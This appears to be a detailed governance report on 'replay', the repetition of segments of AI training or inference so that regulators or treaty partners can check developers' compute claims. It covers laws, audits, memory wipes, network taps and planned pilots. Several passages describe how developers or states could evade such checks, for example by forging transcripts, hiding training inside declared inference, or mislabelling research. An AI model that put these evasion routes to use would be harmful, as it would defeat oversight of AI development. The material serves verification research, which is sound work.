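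Developers could make the first commitment when they notify the Commission of a training run under the EU's notification rule. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give this notice when they commit resources to a run, up to two weeks before training starts. A developer could submit hashes of its data, code and settings with the notice, when it would be too early to invent a transcript that fits the finished weights.

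The regulator would also have to decide which computing counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) warns that ambiguities in the counting rules create loopholes. For example, one model may generate the data used to train another. Replay can measure the operations in both jobs, but the law has to specify whether to add them together.

No known law requires replay or explicitly gives a regulator the right to carry it out. The AI Act comes closest. The Commission can request documents under Article 91, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. It is unclear whether these powers would let the Commission demand every checkpoint or order a company to repeat part of a run. A company could still agree to a replay.

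### Reporting and outside checks in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework. If a developer promised a certain amount of safety training in its framework, replay could help the state check whether it did that training.

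Legislators weakened the bill's enforcement provisions before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier version would have required independent audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to another Assembly analysis. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final law has no such requirement.

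A penalty of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, so better replay would do little to deter false claims unless penalties were larger. If a regulator replayed parts of one model in four, with a 64 percent chance of exposing a false claim each time, the overall chance of detection would be 16 percent. By Cankaya's rule, the penalty would then deter only companies that expected to gain less than $160,000 by lying. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would deter only those expecting to gain less than $1 million, unless companies also feared damage to their reputations.

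Proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier of AI. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

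Evaluators with the same access as employees could arrange a replay without any new hardware, because they could see the code and ask for checkpoints. They would have to choose the segments themselves and check that the company's software didn't just return the expected answer. But an evaluator who depends on the company's permission can't insist on any of this. The AI Futures Project notes that creating an agency able to compel audits may require an act of Congress.

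Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year. Under this proposal, the center would also lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes of verification technology.

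### An audit of all a company's computing

The most detailed domestic proposal would audit everything a company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow AI development by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable. To show that it had done so, a company would take four steps:

1. It logs every job with the type of chip, the chip-hours used and other details. For research jobs these include the code and datasets, and for customer requests they include the model and the amount of text.
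2. People and AI systems classify the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its computing was idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with known errors and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. A third-party auditor checks the result.

In the proposal's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

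Companies would make the first disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, so that California could penalize false ones. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with greater liability, such as financial reports.

They don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to game it. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure, though that figure is an estimate for a system companies have yet to build. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent. This is still far below the 64 percent in the example, so most of the slowdown would remain. But the same error would undermine a limit on individual training runs, because 6 percent of the computing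 at a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says an auditor has to confirm that the computing it can see was used as the company claims, and that there is no computing it can't see. Replay helps with the first task. For a research job, the auditor could run the logged code on the logged data for a short stretch and compare the results with those the company saved. For a customer request, it could check whether the named model gives the recorded reply. These checks would make it harder for a company to log a training run as customer service.

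The auditor could choose jobs at random in proportion to their chip-hours, the method already used in the proposal for its 30 project descriptions. If 6 percent of the logged hours had false descriptions, 30 draws would have an 84 percent chance of including at least one false entry, and 49 draws would have a 95 percent chance. The auditor would still have to replay a small part of the job to recognize that the entry was false.

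Under some customers' contracts, the company keeps none of their data. The log would record how much text passed through the model but not the text itself, so the auditor would have nothing to replay. A dishonest company could therefore label hidden research as work for these customers. The auditor might compare these entries with payments, or ask the customers to confirm them.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two other ways around the rules, because a company might use them without explicitly lying. It could have outside firms do some of the research on those firms' chips, or it could classify capabilities research as something else. Replay would not reveal either one. Even if every logged job were genuine, the auditor would still have to decide what each job was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider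 the boundary of capabilities research too fuzzy to define perfectly, and would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little.

### Cost, secrets and small developers

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. At $2 an hour, the chip time costs about $14 million, and replaying 20 of the run's 1,000 segments costs about $280,000.

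Making the training exactly repeatable could cost more than the replay. At the 1.6 to 8.2 percent slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a smaller model, it would add between $220,000 and $1.1 million. A regulator could avoid much of this cost by accepting small differences between the original and the replay, since it would mostly check coarse claims. It could also restrict replay to a few companies. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to select only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

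Companies may object more strongly to revealing their code and data. Public disclosure rules can let companies redact documents before publication, as the August 2025 version of SB 53 did (Stanford Law School, 2025). An inspector who replays a segment needs the unredacted code and data, but can work on the company's premises and publish only the result. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could help, because the company could wipe their memories afterwards. Replaying customer requests also raises the problem of users' privacy.

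Secrecy is a greater obstacle when the developer is foreign. If a European regulator wanted to replay an American company's training run at a data center in the United States, it would probably need American cooperation. The regulator would then face some of the difficulties of a treaty, even though the rule was domestic.

Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A regulator would need staff who could read the latest training code, and they would be expensive to hire.

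Small developers could struggle to store the checkpoints and make their training repeatable. The thresholds in the EU and California exempt most of them from the strictest duties, and SB 53 requires a less demanding report from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. But a small company may further train another developer's large model. Erben and colleagues would count the original training as well as the new work, so even a modest addition could take the total above the threshold. The small company has no transcript of the original run to submit for replay. The original developer could solve this by registering a hash of its finished weights with the regulator, so that the small company had to account only for its own training.

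## How feasible do critics think replay is for an international agreement?

Most critics accept that an inspector can repeat part of a training run. They doubt that rival states would allow it, or that matching results would show much about whether the run was dangerous.

### Would a state hand over its code?

Replaying a segment requires running the Prover's training program, which a government may regard as one of its most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore make replay depend on a data center that every party trusts.

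The usual reply is that a sealed machine can do the replay and release only the result, as in Cankaya's design. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar design, in which the auditing computer sends out only a signed message confirming that the request was within the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the recorded output.

This protects the Prover as long as every check passes. After a mismatch, the Prover must reveal more to help find the cause, at a time when the Verifier trusts it least. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. How much secrecy a Prover gives up will depend partly on how often honest runs fail the checks.

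Scher and Thiergart also argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. This could make replay usable sooner, but it wouldn't protect secrets, because inspectors who spend months at a site may learn things that a sealed room would hide. So secrecy is a serious objection to using replay soon. It would matter less if someone built a sealed room that both sides accepted, or if governments chose to publish AI research, as Plan A proposes.

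### Would a match show that the run was lawful?

A matching replay confirms that a declaration is true, but a true declaration can still describe forbidden training. In July 2026 a critic of Plan A objected that proponents of replay had explained how to check that the declared program ran, but not how to tell whether it was training. The critic thought the problem was probably solvable.

Rice's theorem, a result in theoretical computer science, implies that no automatic method can determine for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, such as improving a model. A Verifier can get around this by restricting which programs it accepts, for example by requiring the Prover to write its code using a limited number of standard operations. Some lawful programs would then fail the test. Plan A's team replied to the critic that its list of approved models and inference programs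 avoids the problem.

The list works well for models that rarely change, but somebody has to examine every new entry. If 20 companies each updated their inference software once a week, the two governments would have to approve about 1,000 versions a year.

A training rule that limits FLOP is much easier to check than one that restricts the purpose of the computing, because the Verifier can count operations without working out what they were for. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define the capabilities research they want companies to cut back. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large gains in capability with the computing the rule permits.

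Cankaya expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough, and that the rules governments negotiate will depend largely on what they can verify. Replay suits rules that negotiators can state as a test of a program, its data or its results. But they may choose a rule because it is easy to check, even if it does little to reduce the risk.

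### Can inspectors replay training that keeps changing?

Replay is simplest for a training run with a fixed dataset and a clear beginning and end. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. An agent may learn on live websites, which may have changed by the time of the replay. A developer may also keep training a model while customers use it. In Dean and Larsen's example of how a company divides its computing, 2 percent goes to customer requests that later feed into training. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules.

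A Prover can make much of this repeatable by keeping better records. If it saves each page the agent received, it can give those pages to the model during the replay instead of restoring the old website. The text of ten million attempts, at 50,000 tokens each and two bytes per token, would take up only one terabyte. If each attempt also included 100 screenshots of 200 kilobytes, the total would be about 200 terabytes.

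Saved pages let the Verifier check how the model responded to them, but they don't prove that a website sent them, so a Prover could invent pages to make a false transcript pass. A network tap could confirm what came from outside the data center. But an agent may also train in simulated environments inside it, and the Verifier would have to replay those as well. The transcript would also have to record which version of the model made each attempt, since the weights change during the run.

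Continuous training has no final checkpoint, but the Verifier doesn't need one, because the Prover could commit to its records every day and the Verifier could sample segments from the day before. A FLOP limit is harder to apply, since it would have to cover all the training that went into the weights. If a model receives another 10²⁴ FLOP each month, it passes 10²⁵ in ten months, although no single month comes close. Ansari cites a warning that when developers keep refining an old model, it becomes unclear what counts as a distinct one.

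A commenter on Cankaya's draft raised a more practical problem. Any software update can silently break exact repetition, so developers would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. This burden would fall on lawful and forbidden work alike, giving everyone a reason to keep serious work off the monitored chips. The commenter predicted an enormous slowdown, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured one of a few percent. But they tested one model on eight chips, and under a treaty a whole industry's software would have to stay repeatable as it changed. New training methods are therefore likely to make replay harder and less complete, but not impossible.

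### Does a limit on training computing still protect anyone?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two thirds each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that once took 2.7 × 10²⁶. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²³. Under Shavit's formula, inspectors would then have to examine about 27 times as many chips.

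Developers can also exploit gaps in the rule. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent as much computing as a model's main training. A developer could also train a large "teacher" model above the limit, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. Replay and compute accounting might expose the teacher, but that would help only if the treaty covered unreleased models.

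Developers can also get around a training limit by giving a finished model more computing each time it answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI warn that this shift may be undermining the assumptions behind training thresholds. But it also limits how widely a new model can be used at first, which governments might welcome. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, if each task takes 100 times as much computing, a company with enough chips for a million copies of a new model could immediately run the equivalent of only 10,000.

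Defenders of computing limits reply that the alternatives are harder to measure. The United Nations brief on verification points out that computing can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it to develop frontier models. Governments can also lower the limit over time, but Ansari cites research that found that models well below today's thresholds can pose significant risks, and that a limit low enough to stop them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

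This objection applies mainly to FLOP limits, and replay can support other rules. For example, it can help show that the model a government tested came from the declared run, however little computing that run used. But if dangerous runs become smaller, they also become easier to hide on chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. A treaty that relied on a FLOP limit would therefore help only for a while, and how long would depend on how fast algorithms improve.

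### Would governments let inspectors in?

An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* presents this as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals could both gain from a deal but neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

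Replay could help with that fear, but it offers little to a government that doesn't want limits at all, perhaps because it expects to win the race. Replay has one political advantage over some other proposals, which is that it only checks what the chips did. Ansari expects many countries to reject chips that a foreign power could switch off remotely.

Some advocates think existing verification tools are good enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centers, question them and examine the hardware. Such inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training runs, as inspectors already do for violations at banks and nuclear power plants. If that is right, governments don't have to wait for replay. But under a treaty, the staff of AI companies and data centers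 might have their own government's help in deceiving the inspectors, which bank staff usually don't have.

Others think better tools would make an agreement more politically feasible. David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty becomes less costly, and so more likely, as verification tools come closer to being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that early work could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. It predicts that the worst political difficulties will be over detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Replay in data centers would avoid that problem.

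Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a disagreement among American experts about the purpose of the official US-China dialogue on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Brookings objects that this treats the dialogue like an arms-control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could instead set up a way to manage crises. McGuire's agreements would need some form of verification, while crisis management might need little or none.

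IFP recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both would benefit from sharing advances in AI testing and safety. Sharing a safety test would reveal much less than replaying a training run, so it may be an easier place to start. Carnegie also notes that China already requires developers to register and test their models, so its officials have experience overseeing them.

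A slowdown has some support inside the United States. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter asking the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Neither the letter nor the poll shows that Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in their data centers.

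Plan A starts with an international deal, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that beginning with domestic rules and expanding them later may be good. It argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. Starting domestically would also give developers time to learn to keep replayable records before any foreign inspector asked for them.

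### Replay in the April 2026 taxonomy

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on how well they would suit different kinds of agreement and on how ready they are: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. Replay belongs to the category "proof-of-learning and proof-of-training", which includes the work of Jia and colleagues and Shavit's 2023 proposal. Ansari considers it a strong fit for a treaty among many states, but says it still requires R&D, which means that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

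| Mechanism | Readiness | Fit for a treaty among many states |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Currently deployable | Limited |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Strong |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Strong |
| TEEs that certify what a chip ran | Requires R&D | Usable with caveats |
| Proof of training, including replay | Requires R&D | Strong |
| FLOP meters built into chips | Requires R&D | Strong |
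| Cryptographic approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | Strong |

For proof of training used by a national regulator or in a deal between two states, the fit drops to "applicable with caveats".

Ansari estimates that the mechanisms a treaty most needs will take six to eight years or more. Chip manufacturing may spread to more countries in that time, which would make it harder to require new security features. Ansari expects that the chance to require them will end between about 2032 and 2036. Work that started in April 2026 and took eight years would finish in 2034, two years too late if that chance ends in 2032.

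That timetable is probably too long for replay, because it includes four years for new chips to spread, and replay with network taps and separate clusters could work with existing chips. Nguyen and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma, have also tested working systems on small models, so the claim that there are no prototypes needs qualifying. The rating is fairer for a secret frontier run that two rivals have to check together, which nobody has tried.

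The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, and Ansari did not formally survey experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view. Classified work may be further ahead than published work. Ansari advises governments to fund this research now and not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

### Should inspectors check inference first?

The AI Futures Project and Cankaya would both start with inference, because it is easier to check than training. There may also be a commercial market for such checks. Anthropic points out that customers can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted another model to save money. If companies adopt proofs of inference for this reason, a treaty could use them too.

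Inference checks also don't have to stop training completely. If 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing is hidden, as Plan A's team estimates, and the checks make training on all other chips 200 times slower, the hidden and declared chips could do about the same amount of forbidden training. Making the checks perfect would then remove only half of that training.

Whether inference checks could slow training 200-fold depends on the kind of training. Suppose each rack can send out only 10 megabytes a second. A developer trains a trillion-weight model by exchanging updates after every 20 ten-second steps, and compresses each 4-terabyte update 150-fold. Sending one update takes about 44 minutes, so training is about 14 times slower. If replay also exposes all but 1 percent of false output, the developer can send only 100 kilobytes of hidden data a second. Each update then takes about three days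 to send, and training is more than 1,000 times slower.

Reinforcement learning, which a developer can split between declared and hidden chips, needs far less communication. A rack limited to 100 kilobytes a second could still send out one 50,000-token attempt every second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. Its author has more hope for stricter versions, but adds that their effectiveness would be unpredictable in an intelligence explosion.

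Lui cautions against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but doesn't call it useless or argue for rushing into verified training. The main argument for training verification is that it would let some training continue, for example below an agreed FLOP limit. If the parties to a treaty can verify only inference, they have to ban training even when both sides consider it safe. Companies could then serve only the models they already had, and pressure for exceptions would probably grow.

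Plan A would also move to verified training in its second phase, so the two sides disagree mostly about how to divide money and effort now. If inference checks took two years to develop and training checks took five, starting both today would leave three years in which a treaty could allow only inference. If researchers started on training checks only after finishing inference checks, that period would last five years.

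## What has to be built and tested before replay could be used?

Engineers have tested some of the parts needed to check inference, but most of what a Verifier would need to replay a rival's training run is still a design or a small experiment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on it as a small group of engineers, and Cankaya thinks the field has too few people and too little agreement on what to build.

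### The unfinished parts

Baker and colleagues list the main research tasks for each kind of verification. Six of them bear directly on replay.

| Task | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for code and data made to fool a replay | Choi and colleagues' tests on models with up to 1 billion weights | Trials against skilled forgers; tests for reinforcement learning |
| Models of how fast a job should run and how much power it should use | Measurements on single chips | A way to estimate the best speed an unfamiliar program could reach |
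| Network taps | Published designs and a pilot | A way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job |
| Sensors outside the chips | Laboratory recordings | Sensors for thousands of chips that both sides accept |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures | Early research on detecting tampering | Protection that would hold against a state |
| Small trusted clusters | Designs such as Cankaya's sealed room | A working cluster that two rivals have accepted |

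Building the taps and sensors is mostly an engineering problem, and Baker and colleagues suggest that existing devices might be good enough. The tests for false code and data are harder to plan because nobody knows whether a reliable test exists.

The enclosures may matter less than the others, because Cankaya's design relies mainly on guards, cameras and sensors.

Replaying a run on different chips from the originals has become easier. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) can reproduce an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, for training as well as inference. A Verifier could therefore do this part of a replay on processors from a supplier it trusts. But a full replay also has to reproduce the other operations and the order in which chips combine their results.

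### Open problems in proving a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems for their cryptographic design, including proving the gradient calculation, covering more kinds of training, and telling tampering from hardware faults. They see the central engineering problem as working out which packets on a cable carry which numbers from the training program. This problem would also affect an ordinary replay that used taps, because a tap records packets while a replay produces lists of numbers. The Verifier can't compare the two without knowing how the original program divided the numbers among packets.

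The chips would also have to hash their intermediate results without slowing training much. In tests, hashing took 1.6 to 3.3 percent of training time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a better program to reduce that to 0.5 to 1.5 percent, but they have not yet written one.

### How long does it take to wipe a rack?

For the memory wipes in Plan A to be useful, the Verifier would need proof that nothing survived them. Amodo has tested a way to provide it, which samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes:

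1. The Verifier sends the Prover's machine a random seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory.
3. The Verifier asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

If the Prover had kept something else in memory, it would have to recalculate the missing numbers and wouldn't have time. The processor in Amodo's test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the team chose a method in which recalculating any of the requested numbers takes at least 65,536 hashes.

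This protection takes a lot of computing. Filling 130 gigabytes in one piece would require calculating about 2,000 times as many hashes as the processor stored, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into blocks made the job much faster. The team estimated from tests on a server with H200 chips that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

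Disks take much longer. The team took about 95 minutes to fill a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, because the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Both the 24 hours and the 43 minutes are projections, since the team has not wiped a whole rack.

The team aims to leave less than one gigabyte of memory unwiped, by starting the machine with a minimal operating system. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the team wiped more than 1,900 megabytes out of 2 gigabytes, along with an attached drive. A rack is harder to wipe because the Prover could move data between devices unless the Verifier tests them all at once. Network switches also have memory, which the team doesn't yet know how to wipe.

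The longer a wipe takes, the less often operators can do it. An operator willing to lose 5 percent of its chip time could do a 43-minute wipe every 14 hours or a 24-hour wipe every 20 days. Suppose a Prover is secretly training a model with a trillion weights, and each rack can receive only 10 megabytes a second. At one byte per weight, reloading the changed weights after a wipe would take about 28 hours. The rack would never finish reloading if it were wiped every 14 hours, unless the Prover could compress the changes, but if it were wiped every 20 days, the Prover would lose only about 6 percent of its time to reloading.

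Wipes could therefore be useful if operators kept the disks outside the racks, which Amodo plans to study. They are still too slow to be enough by themselves. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says wipes would have to happen every few minutes, and its author knew of no prototype that met this standard or the alternative standards for replay and compute accounting.

### Who is doing the work?

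Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with replay on one rack of H200 chips. The replay uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's replies despite small differences in rounding, so the pilot tests inference rather than training.

Amodo has also graded its progress on the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's taps and replay would need. According to *Fides*, an open-source project that tries out some of these tasks in software, four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track and one was uncertain. These numbers add up to 18, so at least one is wrong, but most of the work had not begun or was behind. Work on making inference software and network traffic repeatable had not started, and the security of the replay servers was not on track.

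*Fides* simulates a Prover that hides one training step in each period of declared inference. Random checks have about a 46 percent chance of catching the Prover in one period and more than a 99.7 percent chance over ten periods. This supports the mathematics of sampling, but the activity records are artificial, and six of the 17 tasks involve physical equipment that no software project can test.

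More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organized in San Francisco on May 17, 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which model is running. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that replays inference despite nondeterminism, and Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on logging a model's inputs and outputs so that a Verifier can sample them later. Participants raised verifying training as a direction for future research. The event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), lists as an open question how replay can give strong guarantees when results vary and the Prover may be manipulating them.

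The workshop summary also lists sources of support:

- The organizers offered quick research grants.
- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people starting or joining organizations in the field.
- The Institute for Progress offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help in finding money and staff to carry it out.
- Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes.

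This support can start projects, but fitting out whole data centers would take much more money.

For verification research, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives priority to equipment that would restrict existing data centers to inference. It also recommends faster work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that protect private data, as long as the work is open enough that no single company or government can control the results. Rodriguez and Cox summarize an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, makes a similar request to engineers and says companies should be setting up divisions for this work.

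How accurate replay has to be also depends on other questions on the agenda, such as how much an intelligence explosion would slow down with less computing. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that it would go about six times slower with a tenth of the computing, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If that is right, checks that let a Prover hide a tenth of its computing would still slow an intelligence explosion a great deal. Larsen wants better evidence because the estimate depends on the uncertain pace of AI software improvement.

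### What do the timelines refer to?

Published estimates of how long verification will take range from weeks to ten years, largely because they describe different systems and stages of work.

| Time | System | What would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Cankaya's taps and sealed rooms | Installation in existing data centers; this is a design requirement, not a forecast |
| One to two years | Plan A's monitoring, according to Astral Codex Ten | The technology to begin monitoring, starting with inference |
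| A few years | Rules for data centers, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verification of AI development and deployment, if governments make a serious effort |
| About 36 months | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' cryptographic design | A deployable proof of concept for the main training run of an ordinary, dense model |
| Five and a half to eight years | Metering built into chips, according to Ansari | Working devices in wide enough use |
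| Six to ten years | New chips designed for verification, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Chips that regulators could rely on |

The shortest estimates assume that other work has already succeeded. Installing Cankaya's system could take weeks, but only after engineers had designed, tested and manufactured the parts. Judging by Amodo's progress grades, one to two years also looks optimistic for Plan A unless many more people join the work.

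If the work had started when the paper appeared in June 2026, the 36 months would end in mid-2029. Governments would then have a proof of concept but would still need to install the system and extend it to reinforcement learning. The table has no estimate specifically for replaying a rival's secret training run in a sealed room.

Developers also need to know which rule their tools are meant to check. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check many rules and others only one.

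### A sensible order of trials

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies, and tests in which attackers try to defeat the proposed systems. A sensible plan would start with an honest company, because a test by attackers is not very informative if honest runs often fail verification.

**A voluntary replay inside one company.** A developer could train a model with 10²³ FLOP, divide the run into 1,000 segments and let outsiders replay them all. The replay would cost about $140,000 in chip time, at $2 an hour for an H100. If every segment matched, the outsiders could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of honest segments fail to match on that system. That limit might be too high, because at a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a Verifier that replayed 20 segments of an honest run would have about a 6 percent chance of a false alarm.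 Checking inference needs a much lower failure rate, because Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day.

No frontier developer has announced such a trial of training. Amodo's pilot is a step toward a trial of inference. Verde, described in Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, is a commercial precedent, but its referee can see the model and data.

**A test by attackers.** Outside experts would try to forge transcripts, tamper with taps and hide training among declared work. If they submitted 59 forged transcripts and replay exposed them all, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of forgeries of that kind. The result would be little evidence about methods the attackers hadn't thought of. Cankaya warns that a state could practice in secret on a copy of the equipment, so the attackers should also have a copy and plenty of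 time. They should also report how much computing each forgery took.

This kind of testing has begun for some verification tools, though not for replay of a frontier training run. Amodo Design reports that Lucid Computing is operating a testbed on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The team's independence matters because companies that build verification equipment benefit when it passes.

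**A joint exercise between states.** Amodo Design suggests following the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions. The United States and China have not yet held a comparable exercise for AI. They could begin with a model whose code, data and weights are already public, so that neither side would risk revealing secrets. Each would train a copy in its own data center and let the other replay parts of the training run, with a few false segments inserted by agreement.

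The exercise should include a mismatch that neither team expects, to test whether the teams can find its cause without revealing more than they agreed to.
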